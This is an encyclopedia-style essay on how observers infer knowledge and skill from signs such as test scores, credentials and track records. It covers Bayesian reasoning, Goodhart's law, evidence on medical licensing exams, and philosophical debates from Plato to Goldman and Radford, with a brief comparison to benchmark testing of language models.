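# Inferring Knowledge and Capability from Behaviour

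## What it means to infer knowledge from a sign

People cannot observe knowledge directly, so they infer that someone knows a fact, or knows how to do a job, from things that are easier to see, such as right answers, a confident manner, a diploma or past success. An *indicator* is an observable property that people treat as a sign of knowledge or capability. An observer may mistakenly credit someone with knowledge they lack, or overlook knowledge they have. Philosophers discuss what would make such an inference sound, statisticians have tools for measuring how often it fails, and people who test AI systems now face the same problem with machines.

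Choosing a doctor is a familiar case. Rothenfluh and Schulz (2017), in *Physician Rating Websites*, asked a panel of Swiss physicians, and then 211 members of the public, which features matter for identifying a good doctor and which of them a patient can judge after a first visit. Both groups thought that patients can judge the premises, the staff, the organisation of the practice and the doctor's manner, but not technical skill or the outcome of care, which both considered very important. Patients may not even try to judge technical skill. Patients in *Quality in general practice consultations*, a study in a poor area of Scotland, generally took the doctor's technical competence for granted, and the doctor's appearance and mannerisms influenced their view of it.

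The signs patients use to choose a surgeon may have little to do with the quality of care. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) compared the online ratings of 590 American heart surgeons with their patients' death rates in the 30 days after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. The correlation was −0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The typical rating rested on only four reviews, and nearly four in five surgeons averaged 4 or more out of 5, which left little room to separate good surgeons from bad ones. Thin data may therefore explain part of the result, but the ratings are still a poor guide for a patient who has nothing else to go on.

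### The examiner, the inquirer and two kinds of knowledge

The professor who once examined the doctor already knew the answers, but the patient doesn't. *Fake knowledge-how* (Carter and Navarro) reports that in 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams criticised theorists of knowledge for attending mostly to the *examiner*, who already has a piece of knowledge and wants to find out whether someone else has it. Williams drew attention instead to the *inquirer*, who lacks the knowledge and wants to find someone who has it. An examiner can compare each answer with the correct one, but an inquirer has to use some other property that tends to go with being right.

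An examiner who hears a correct answer must still infer whether the person knew it, because a right answer can come from luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a man who flips a coin and confidently believes, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know that it would. Asking more questions helps, since luck rarely produces fifty right answers, but the examiner must then infer from those answers how the person would do on questions that were not asked.

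The kind of knowledge also matters. *Knowledge-that* is knowledge of a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug. *Knowledge-how* is knowing how to do something, such as stitch an artery. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that the two are distinct and that no amount of factual knowledge is enough to give someone a skill. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is a form of knowing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a standard objection to their view. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a way she could swim, but she still doesn't know how to swim. Many intellectualists reply that she knows the fact in the wrong way, because she has only identified the method by watching it, whereas a skilled swimmer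 represents the same method practically, in a form that guides her own movements. Critics find this notion of a practical way of knowing obscure, or suspect that it is just knowledge-how under another name.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to anyone who has to judge a swimmer or a surgeon. Carter and Navarro point out that Ryle's followers and most leading intellectualists agree that whoever knows how to do something has, roughly, the ability to do it. This means being able to succeed reliably under normal conditions, which a single lucky success does not establish. Successful performance is therefore the natural indicator of knowledge-how, as correct statements are of knowledge-that. The beginner at the poolside would pass a written test on swimming without being able to swim. Such a test can still be useful evidence of skill, but only where people who write good answers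 can usually swim too.

Often the observer sees neither the statements nor the performance. Carter and Navarro describe an imaginary therapist, Marion, who has a luxurious clinic, expensive clothes and a technical vocabulary. His treatments hardly ever work, and the patients who improve do so through the placebo effect and luck. A newcomer to the town has no access to his former patients, so she judges by the decor, which is not foolish if successful practitioners can generally afford good decor. They also describe a lawyer, Sadie, with diplomas from renowned universities where she learned almost nothing. The diplomas are good evidence that she had the chance to learn law, but her clients take them as evidence that she learned it.

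### Hit rates, false alarms and Bayes' rule

An indicator's value depends on its *hit rate*, the probability that it appears when the knowledge is present, and its *false-alarm rate*, the probability that it appears when the knowledge is absent. Medical writers call the hit rate sensitivity, and they call one minus the false-alarm rate specificity. If the hit rate is below 1, some people who have the knowledge will go unrecognised, and if the false-alarm rate is above 0, some people who lack it will get credit.

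Neither frequency answers the inquirer's question. She has seen the indicator and wants the probability that this person knows. For that she also needs the *base rate*, the share of candidates who have the knowledge before anyone looks for the indicator. Bayes' rule, here in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* recommends for reasoning from effects back to causes, combines the three:

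P(knows | indicator) = (base rate × hit rate) / [(base rate × hit rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

Suppose that 30% of candidates have the knowledge, that 90% of those who have it show the indicator, and that 20% of those who lack it show the indicator as well. Then:

P(knows | indicator) = (0.3 × 0.9) / [(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2)] = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

Among 1,000 candidates, 270 would know and show the indicator, and 140 would show it without knowing. The indicator more than doubles the probability that a candidate knows, but about one in three candidates who show it do not know. Its absence is more informative, because only 30 of the 590 candidates without it know, so the probability falls to about 0.05. An employer who hires only candidates with the indicator will seldom reject someone who knows, but will quite often hire someone who does not.

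The calculation is quicker in odds. The *likelihood ratio* of an indicator is its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The odds of knowledge beforehand are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1.93, which is a probability of 0.66 again. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is useless as evidence, however impressive it looks.

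The base rate is the easiest part to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, in a population where 3% use heroin. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, about twice that of the indicator above, but a person who tests positive has only a 23% chance of being a user, because 97% of the population are non-users and one in ten of them also tests positive. Similarly, when few people in a field have a skill, even a demanding test will pass more people who lack it than people who have it, unless its false-alarm rate is very low.

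Many indicators are scores rather than yes-or-no results. An examination has a different hit rate and false-alarm rate at each pass mark, and lowering the pass mark raises both. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it, the *AUC*, summarises all the pass marks in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen person who lacks it, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score that ranks people no better than chance, and 1 for a score that places everyone who has the knowledge above everyone who lacks it. Because the AUC compares one person from each group, it doesn't depend on the size of the groups. The drug test, treated as a score with two values, has an AUC of about 0.93, even though more than three-quarters of its positive results are wrong.

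### Coaching and Goodhart's law

These figures hold only while people keep behaving as they did when the figures were measured. Suppose the candidates learn which indicator the employer looks for, and those who lack the knowledge take coaching in how to show it. The false-alarm rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while candidates who have the knowledge show the indicator as often as before.

P(knows | indicator) = 0.27 / [0.27 + (0.7 × 0.6)] = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

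The likelihood ratio has dropped from 4.5 to 1.5. The indicator used to make knowledge more likely than not, but now it raises the probability only slightly above the base rate of 0.3. If better coaching raised the false-alarm rate to 0.9, the indicator would carry no information.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. It is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An indicator is informative because people with the knowledge produce it more readily than people without it. Once the indicator itself is rewarded, people without the knowledge have a reason to produce it too, and an employer who still relies on the old figures will be far too confident.

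The modern wording is too strong, though, because coaching can also teach. If the lessons gave slightly under half of the ignorant candidates the knowledge, raising the base rate from 0.3 to 0.6, and the other two rates stayed at 0.9 and 0.2, a candidate who showed the sign would have a 0.87 probability of having the knowledge. The inference depends on whether showing the sign is easier than acquiring the knowledge. A therapist can plainly decorate an office more easily than learn the profession, but passing a long and varied examination may be no easier than learning the material, and the evidence from medicine on this point is fairly encouraging.

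Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States through about 455,000 admissions of older patients. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter of the certification examination had a 7-day death rate 8% lower, in relative terms, than those whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter. With a death rate of 3.5%, that is a difference of roughly three deaths per thousand admissions. The ratings that the doctors had received at the end of their hospital training predicted none of the outcomes, which is surprising, since one would expect years of observation at the bedside to predict them better than an examination. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*,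 found that a score one standard deviation higher on the American licensing examination was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital. They worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the score data and has an interest in the answer. Still, the scores on both examinations have kept some of their predictive value, even though doctors prepare hard for them and careers depend on them.

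### Infallible, reliable, and known to be reliable

People who disagree about whether a sign "really shows" knowledge often conflate three questions: whether the sign is infallible, whether it is reliable among the people concerned, and whether the observer can know that it is reliable.

An infallible indicator would have a false-alarm rate of zero in every possible circumstance. Edward Craig, a philosopher who explains the concept of knowledge through the inquirer's need for a good informant, thinks that no such indicator exists. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain, 2004) reports his reason: whatever property we choose, we could always learn something else about the person that would sharply lower our estimate of the probability that they have the knowledge. Sadie's diploma is a good sign until her clients learn something about her student years that casts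 doubt on it. This shows only that inferences from signs are open to correction. Every test could be passed without the knowledge it tests for, and pointing this out does not show how often it happens.

A sign's reliability is how often it correctly indicates knowledge, and this depends on the population as well as the sign. *Providers' knowledge of diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis using vignettes* compared doctors who had a standard medical degree with other people who offered treatment in rural Bihar, India. Across all providers, the doctors knew more about tuberculosis. Among those who said that they treat tuberculosis, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group, so the degree may still be informative. But a patient with tuberculosis chooses from this smaller group, so she needs to know the gap within it rather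 than the gap across all providers.

Barn County, a 1976 example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is an extreme case of the same thing. Its roadside is full of façades that look exactly like barns to a passing driver. Looking like a barn from the road is an excellent indicator of being a barn elsewhere, but a very poor one there. A driver with no reason to suspect the trick cannot tell from the road which kind of county he is in.

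Like the driver, an observer may have no way to find out whether an indicator is reliable. To measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate, someone must establish by other means who has the knowledge. Okike and colleagues could do this for heart surgeons because five American states publish adjusted death rates. Most professions have no such record, and even a death rate is only another indicator of skill. Abulela and colleagues attributed about 5% of the variation in patients' deaths to the doctor and 12% to the hospital. Philosophers disagree about whether an observer needs this kind of check before her belief is justified. Process reliabilists think it is enough that she formed the belief in a way that yields mostly truths. Access internalists think only what she can become aware of by reflection can justify it. On the reliabilist view, a patient who trusts a reliable sign has a better justified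 belief than Marion's patient, even if neither could explain why. That may well be right about justification, but it gives neither patient a way to tell whether the sign she trusts is reliable.

The same questions arise when the candidate is a machine. Developers train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by adjusting its many internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it further towards answers that people or automatic checks score as good. They test it by giving it questions or tasks, often a fixed set with known answers (a *benchmark*), and counting how many it gets right. A developer with the answer key is an examiner. Someone who asks the model a medical question that she cannot answer herself is an inquirer, and for her the model's test score serves the same purpose as a doctor's diploma. Gray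 and colleagues measured the value of an examination score among people who had finished medical school and hospital training. A model with the same score comes from a different population, so its false-alarm rate has to be measured separately.

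## Whether someone who lacks knowledge can recognise someone who has it

To check whether a sign of medical knowledge is reliable, someone seems to need to know already which of her neighbours is right about medicine, and if she knew that, she would hardly need their advice. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether she can avoid this circularity.

### Plato's doctor and the pretender

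In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates questions Critias, an Athenian aristocrat who has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself and the lack of it. The idea has an obvious political attraction. A ruler who could tell what other people know would hand each task to someone who understood it, and his city would make no mistakes. Socrates replies that a man with this knowledge and no other could not even tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one:

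1. To tell a real doctor from a pretender, one must find out whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients rightly.
2. Only someone who knows medicine can find that out.
3. So only someone who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

In the other crafts too, a craftsman can usually recognise a fellow craftsman, but an outsider can't. Socrates concedes that the science of science might help a person test others more surely on a subject he has already learnt. It doesn't help someone who has yet to learn the subject.

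The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The doubtful premise is that only someone with medical knowledge can tell whether a doctor treats patients rightly. *Charmides* treats the examination as an inspection of the doctor's words and acts, but a villager can look at his patients instead. She can see without medical knowledge that a neighbour who could not walk in March is walking in May. *Perceptual Self-Consciousness and the Third Offering to the Savior*, a commentary on the dialogue, similarly says in passing that we may reasonably know that someone has knowledge we lack if it shows in successful action that an ignorant person could not manage.

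Socrates could answer that a patient's recovery doesn't show that the healer cured them. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain fever recover within a week without treatment. A healer who treats twenty of them and sees sixteen recover in that time has done no better than if they had gone untreated. If only 10% recovered without treatment, the probability of sixteen recoveries in twenty by luck would be below one in a trillion. The villager therefore has to know how often untreated people recover, but she can learn this without knowing any medicine, by watching them patiently and counting honestly.

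Plato's argument that only a doctor can recognise a doctor still holds in part. A doctor can improve his record by turning away the sickest patients, so a fair comparison must allow for how ill the patients were at the start. The published death rates for American heart surgeons include this adjustment, which takes medical knowledge to make. A layperson can recognise a good doctor without help when the results come quickly, anyone can see them and the patients are similar. Otherwise, she needs help from people who know medicine, and has to decide which of them to trust.

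### The Stoics, the sceptics and the infallible mark

Counting cures gives the villager evidence but no guarantee, since even a very improbable run of luck is possible. The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE, believed that nature had equipped people with something better than such evidence. Their dispute with the sceptics concerned knowledge in general, including knowledge of who is an expert, so it bears directly on how much anyone should demand of a sign of expertise.

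Zeno held that to form a belief is to assent to an *impression*, the way something appears to a person. Some impressions, which he called *cognitive*, guarantee their own truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cicero*, he defined a cognitive impression as one that comes from what is the case, conveys its relevant features accurately, and could not be exactly like an impression that comes from what is not the case. Someone who assented only to cognitive impressions would never be wrong, and the Stoics described an ideal wise person who did this.

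Arcesilaus, who led Plato's old school, the Academy, for more than 25 years in the third century BCE, attacked the last part of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) sets out the standard form of the argument, which in slightly shorter words is:

1. Some impressions are true, and no false impression is cognitive.
2. A true impression that someone could not distinguish from a false one is not cognitive either.
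3. For every true impression there could be a false one that nobody could distinguish from it.
4. So no impression is cognitive.

The sceptics supported the claim about indistinguishable impressions with two sorts of example. Twins, eggs, grains of sand and the imprints of one seal in wax can fool an observer because they are so alike. Dreams and fits of madness can fool him even when the object he seems to perceive is not there. Arcesilaus then argued from the Stoics' own rule that it is irrational to assent to any impression that is not cognitive. If there are no cognitive impressions, the Stoics must conclude that it is irrational to believe anything. It is uncertain whether Arcesilaus believed this himself, because his method was to argue from premises his opponents accepted.

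One Stoic reply was that no two things are exactly alike and that people can train themselves to see the difference. *The Stoic Appeal to Expertise* (Shogry, 2019) explains why the Stoics thought training could change the impression itself. On their theory, an adult perceives a thing by applying stored concepts to what the senses deliver, and an expert has more of these concepts than an amateur. Two eggs that give an amateur indistinguishable impressions can therefore give an expert distinct ones. The Stoics' example was certain egg farmers on the island of Delos. On this view, people without such training should withhold judgement until they acquire it. Cicero, the Roman statesman who sided with the sceptics, answered that it makes no difference whether two impressions are identical or merely indistinguishable to us. However long a farmer practises, some pair of eggs may still be too alike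 for him to tell apart.

Cicero's answer refutes the claim of a guarantee, but it doesn't disprove the farmers' skill, which is a problem for Plato. A visitor who cannot tell two eggs apart can scratch a hidden mark on one, shuffle them out of the farmer's sight and ask him which is which. Someone guessing would get twenty such trials all right about once in a million attempts. The visitor can therefore learn that the farmer can tell the eggs apart, even though she still can't do it herself.

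A different Stoic reply, on one reading of the texts, is that an impression is cognitive because of how it was caused. Shogry defends this reading in *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth*. Many scholars think the Stoics instead meant a special clarity and detail that the perceiver can notice, which leaves them open to the objection that some dreams are just as clear. Shogry imagines a graduate student who reads the Saturday timetable on a Friday and decides to catch the 12:15. The Friday train is due to leave at 11:45, but it is running half an hour late, so he will catch it. His impression that he will catch the train is true only because the delay happens to offset his mistake. Its causal history does not guarantee its truth, so it is not cognitive, however vivid it may be.

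Nobody can use a mark that she cannot detect. Shogry answers this objection by saying that a person can become expert in the circumstances that produce cognitive impressions. She learns to ask whether the light is good, whether she has the training to identify the object and whether her mind is in order, and she withholds assent when they are not. This advice is sensible and may well be what the Stoics meant, but a judgement that the light is good rests on further impressions, and a madman may be sure that he is sane. The expert will make fewer mistakes than other people, but she will not have the guarantee that Zeno promised.

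Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic, reports that Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BCE, ranked impressions by how much checking they had survived. The lowest are merely persuasive. Better ones also fit the other impressions that accompany them, and the best have also survived a deliberate examination of the object and the conditions under which the person perceives it. For example, a man sees a coiled shape in a dark room and takes it for a snake. He looks again and notices that it does not move, but snakes also lie still in winter, so he prods it with a stick before he concludes that it is a rope. He could still be wrong, because a persuasive impression is sometimes false. Carneades accepted this, but held that people can guide their judgements and actions by what is true for the most part. Historians disagree about whether he held this view himself or only offered it in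 answer to the Stoic charge that sceptics could not live.

The argument from indistinguishable impressions does not rule out this fallible kind of sign. A sign that is right 999 times in 1,000 fails Zeno's standard as completely as a coin toss does, but the mere possibility of an impostor does not show how often a sign misleads. The sceptic also needs the Stoic rule against assenting to anything uncertain to conclude that nobody should believe anything. Someone who drops that rule can accept all the sceptic's examples and still trust a well-tested sign.

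A sceptic could still ask how anyone knows that a sign is right 999 times in 1,000, since every check relies on further impressions. Carneades' tests help only if the checks would not all fail together. In a dream, the rope, the stick and the feeling of certainty have the same source, so their agreement is no evidence that the impression is true. Agreement among experts can likewise be worthless as evidence if their views share a source.

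### Craig's good informant

If Plato were right that only people who already know can recognise a knower, it would be puzzling that anybody else bothers to talk about who knows what. Yet people everywhere do. Edward Craig observed that every known language seems to have a comfortable equivalent of "know", and in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) he asked what need the concept meets. He did not look for a definition of knowledge that would survive every counterexample, since he doubted that there was one. He asked what concept a group of people would need if they depended on each other for information. In outline:

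1. People need true beliefs about their surroundings and have to get many of them from others.
2. They therefore need to pick out good informants, who are likely to be right and whom an inquirer can recognise as likely to be right.
3. A concept that did this job for a whole community would closely resemble the concept of knowledge.
4. So the concept of knowledge probably exists to pick out good informants.

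The property that lets people recognise a good informant can be very simple. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching the village might look for a person sitting at the top of a tree.

Kelp (2013), in *A Practical Explication of the Knowledge Rule of Informative Speech Acts*, lists six things that Craig's inquirer wants. The informant should tell her the truth, and she should believe it when he does. He should be as likely to be right as her purposes require, and she should be able to detect this. The two of them must be able to communicate, and he must be within reach. These conditions do not yet describe knowledge. Luigi, one of Craig's characters, knows where the body is buried because he saw it, but he is useless as an informant because he will not tell.

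Craig explains the difference by describing how the concept would change as people began to cooperate. An inquirer who doesn't speak the informant's language can find an interpreter, and one who cannot recognise an expert can ask somebody who can. It then becomes useful to recognise informants who would serve someone else, so it matters less whether an informant is near, talkative and recognisable to this particular inquirer. The informant must also be more reliable, because people who recommend an informant do not know how much a stranger may stake on the answer. The concept then covers Luigi, who has the information and could give it to someone.

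Craig also distinguishes an *informant* from a mere *source of information*. People can extract truths from a source, such as a clock, a barometer or the rings of a tree stump, whereas an informant is a person who tells them something. As MacBain explains, Craig thinks of an informant as a cooperating human who can understand why the inquirer is asking and shares her aim of getting at the truth. A person can also be a mere source. For example, a man who comes in soaked is a source of information about the rain even if he says nothing and has not noticed the weather. Craig ties knowledge to informants only, and uses the distinction to explain why knowledge requires belief, since someone whose behaviour reveals a fact that she does not believe is merely a potential source.

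An inquirer who only wants to know whether it is raining may not care whether she learns it from an informant's report or from his wet clothes, which are as good as a report and possibly better. The difference matters when she does not know exactly what to ask. An informant who sees that she is dressing for a long walk may add that the bridge is down, which nobody could tell from his wet coat. If she has only found a source reliable on one question, she has much less reason to expect that kind of help from it.

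Critics have objected to the link between knowing and informing on several grounds. Hilary Kornblith makes the simplest objection, that people have a concept of knowledge because knowledge exists in the world and they want to describe it. Cassidy-Brinn (2011), in *Epistemic Authority in Context*, replies that we could still ask why people need to talk about knowledge. The reply is fair, but it shows only that Kornblith's view leaves Craig's question open, not that picking out informants is the answer.

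Richard Feldman objected that a person may know something and refuse ever to tell anyone, and that strict standards of reliability would be absurd for someone who wants to find good coffee. MacBain replies that the silent person ought to pass the information on, even if she doesn't. This is unconvincing, because a doctor may know a diagnosis that she has a duty to keep secret. MacBain's more general defence is stronger, since he argues that Craig is explaining what the concept of knowledge is for, and a tool can have a purpose without serving it on every occasion. On the coffee, MacBain replies that people do look for informants who are very likely to be right even in small matters, and that sometimes no one they can ask is good enough. That also seems too strict, since most people would happily take a tip from someone who was merely likely to be right.

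Jonathan Dancy raises the objection that bears most closely on the inquirer. When we are ill we want a doctor whom we can recognise as one, but being recognisable is no part of being a doctor. Likewise, he suggests, the inquirer's need for a sign may be a fact about her predicament and not about knowledge. Dancy also points out that if she relies on other people to recognise an informant, they may be worse at it than she is. MacBain answers that whoever recommends an informant certifies that the informant meets a high standard. But the recommender must then have detected something herself for her certification to be reliable, so the difficulty moves to her. MacBain also doubts that Craig has specified the detectable property precisely enough.

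If Craig is right that the concept of knowledge serves to pick out informants, some signs of knowledge must have worked often enough to be useful, because people would hardly have kept the concept if they had always chosen badly. But his argument does not show that any particular sign is reliable, or that such signs work in fields where people seldom discover that they chose the wrong informant.

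### Goldman's novice and two experts

Suppose that the inquirer has found two apparent experts and they contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the problem of Plato's dialogue in this form. The inquirer is a novice, who has no opinions about the field or none that she trusts, and she will not have time to become an expert before she must decide. An expert, in Goldman's sense, has an extensive stock of true beliefs about the field and the skill to use it on new questions. Someone with a mere reputation for expertise may have neither. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman's case against him comes to this:

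1. A novice usually cannot judge the disputed claims within the experts' field.
2. She can sometimes learn other things about the experts that are evidence of who is more likely to be right.
3. Such evidence can justify her in trusting one expert more than the other.
4. So a novice's trust in an expert need not be blind.

Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that a hearer has some reason to believe what a person says, even when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. This may be true when a stranger gives directions, but it cannot settle a disagreement, because the novice has the same reason to believe each side. Goldman adds that what the novice learns about a speaker can outweigh any initial trust. For example, a driver resting with his eyes shut may believe a voice that describes the passing cars, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

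The novice might begin with the experts' arguments. She usually cannot tell whether their technical premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, but she can notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the novice uses the argument as evidence about the speaker, not as direct proof of the conclusion. He thinks the inference is reasonable but delicate. Speed and polish may come from knowledge or from coaching, and manner is an especially poor guide where people can earn money by seeming authoritative, as expert witnesses can.

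A novice may also find that one expert has something to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may choose to pay for studies of their most promising drugs, so the gap need not come from bias in the researchers' judgement. But readers should still discount a favourable report from a company-sponsored study somewhat, since such reports are so common. A bias shared by a whole profession is harder for a novice to detect, because there may be no unbiased expert to compare with the others.

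A novice might try to identify an expert by credentials or by the opinions of other experts. Goldman treats a diploma as a form of agreement, in which established members of a field certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they regard as fundamental. Both kinds of evidence therefore raise the question of how much another expert's agreement adds.

### When agreement adds nothing

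Goldman's answer uses the likelihood ratio. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. The combined ratio is the product of two parts:

[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)]

Suppose X has a 0.8 probability of believing H if H is true and a 0.2 probability if H is false, so that his belief has a likelihood ratio of 4. A novice who starts at even odds should give H a probability of 0.8 after learning that X believes it. If Y also believes H, is equally reliable and formed his opinion independently, his belief also has a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined ratio is then 16, and the novice's probability for H rises to about 0.94.

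Now let X be a guru and Y a disciple who believes whatever he says. Once X believes H, Y is certain to believe it too, whether it is true or false. The second part is therefore 1/1, and the probability stays at 0.8, even though the disciple is right exactly as often as the guru. If the disciple instead adopted 80% of the guru's true opinions and 80% of his false ones, the second part would be 0.8/0.8, and his agreement would still leave the probability unchanged.

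Y's agreement is evidence that X is right if Y would be more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y might have run his own experiment, or he might have listened to X's reasons and looked hard for objections before accepting them. If he would agree with probability 0.9 when X is right and 0.6 when X is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and his agreement raises the novice's probability that X is right from 0.8 to about 0.86. Most colleagues are probably somewhere between the disciple and the fully independent expert.

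Counting supporters can therefore mislead. Suppose the guru and a hundred disciples believe H, while three independent experts, each as reliable as he is, reject it. The guru's side contributes one factor of 4 in favour of H, and the three experts contribute three factors of 4 against it. The odds on H are then 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06, although 101 of the 104 people believe it. Goldman gives creationism as a real case. Even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with them, since he thinks they depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

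John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts influence each other may assume they are independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman rejects the assumption because people in the same field very often learn from the same teachers and authorities. He seems to be right about that, but a shared teacher does not make two experts' agreement worthless, and the novice can usually expect scientists who criticise each other to be partly independent.

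In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle for discounting dependent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is at least easy to misapply. Suppose the disciples are good at spotting frauds and compared several gurus before choosing one. A novice who is unsure about the guru then learns something from their choice, even though they now repeat everything he says. The formula can allow for this, because a guru whom careful people follow is more likely to be reliable, and so their agreement is more likely when he is right. But the novice has to ask how the disciples came to follow the guru as well as whether they do.

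### Track records that a novice can check

All these signs require the novice to rely on someone's judgement of who is an expert, and Plato would ask how that judgement was first made. Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence, but at first she seems unable to use it. To count how often an expert has been right about medicine or astronomy, she would apparently have to know the right answers.

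His solution is that a novice who cannot judge a statement at one time may find the answer obvious later. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. If novices repeatedly see an astronomer's predictions come true, and could not have made those predictions themselves, they have good reason to think that she knows something they don't. Similarly, a driver who has no idea why her car won't start can hear a mechanic say what will fix it, watch him do it, and turn the key to see whether he was right.

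Guessing is a poor explanation of success when there are many possible answers. A doctor has to choose among thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many. But guessing can explain correct yes-or-no forecasts when the novice sees only the winners. If a thousand people each guess the outcomes of ten coin tosses, on average about one will get all ten right. A novice who meets only that person will be impressed for no good reason, so she needs to know how many others tried and what else the forecaster predicted.

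A record of predictions partly answers Plato. Socrates assumed that testing a doctor means judging his words and acts by the standards of medicine, but a novice can see whether predictions came true without applying those standards. Chains of recommendation can also start from this check. If novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can reasonably infer that the people those experts trained have similar knowledge, and can ask them to assess others in the field. The inference is weaker than the original check because some experts teach badly or certify too generously, so Goldman thinks a novice should also find out about the training.

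Track records solve the problem only partly because a novice often cannot get them. A juror who hears two expert witnesses cannot look up how often each was right before. Outsiders never learn whether some claims were true, and they learn about others only long after they had to decide. A track record also covers only the kind of question that produced it. Astronomers' success in predicting eclipses is no evidence that they are right about the origin of the universe unless the same knowledge and methods bear on both.

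A healer who gives willow bark to everyone with a fever may have a genuine record of making patients feel better. Her neighbours can check that record without knowing any medicine, and they are right to go to her when they have a fever. But they cannot tell from it whether she understands fevers or has only learned one remedy that works, so the record gives them little idea of what she will do when a patient needs something else.

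## Thought experiments that separate right performance from knowledge

The healer's neighbours could see that her remedy worked, but not whether she understood fevers. Philosophers have invented cases to find out how much performance and knowledge can differ. In some, a person knows something without the usual confidence. In others, a person or a machine performs very well but lacks the knowledge an observer would naturally infer.

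### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Colin Radford published the best-known case of the first kind in "Knowledge – By Examples" (1966). In Ambardekar's retelling in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says he knows no English history. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly sure his answers are wrong, yet he gets five out of ten right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. When Tom tells him so, Jean supposes he picked up the date on a Shakespeare course or somewhere similar.

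Radford was attacking the common view that nobody can know a fact without believing it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Jean once learned that Elizabeth died in 1603, and he gives that answer because he remembers it.
2. Someone who remembers a fact knows it.
3. Jean doesn't believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, since he takes his answer for a guess and expects it to be wrong.
4. So a person can know a fact without believing it.

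Jean's score supports the claim that he learned some English history. If a guesser had a 1 in 50 chance of hitting each date, the probability of getting at least five out of ten would be below one in a million. Even if Tom's prompts improved the chance per date to 1 in 10, that probability would be about one in 600. But the score doesn't show that Jean remembered 1603 in particular rather than guessing it. Half of his answers were wrong, and he could not tell them from the right ones. An inquirer who needed the date would therefore have about an even chance of getting the truth from him, so Jean is a poor informant in Craig's sense even if he knows.

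Many philosophers deny that Jean knows. David Armstrong and Radford made little progress in their exchange about the case. Armstrong argued that it is too unclear to test a theory, and that philosophers should first build their theory on firmer evidence and then see how it classifies Jean. Radford answered in 1988 that perhaps the case *is* clear, and that his colleagues had learned their definition of knowledge from too narrow a range of examples.

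Ambardekar gives more specific reasons to doubt that Jean knows the date. Jean may have too little evidence. His uncertainty also raises a problem whether or not he has a good reason for it. If he has a good reason to distrust his answer, that reason undermines whatever evidence he has. If he has no such reason, he is being irrational, which may point to a fault in his thinking so deep that we should hesitate to credit him with knowledge. The worry about good reasons fits Jean well, because someone who gets half his answers wrong ought to distrust them. The worry about irrationality seems weak, since people lose their nerve in examinations without having anything much wrong with their minds.

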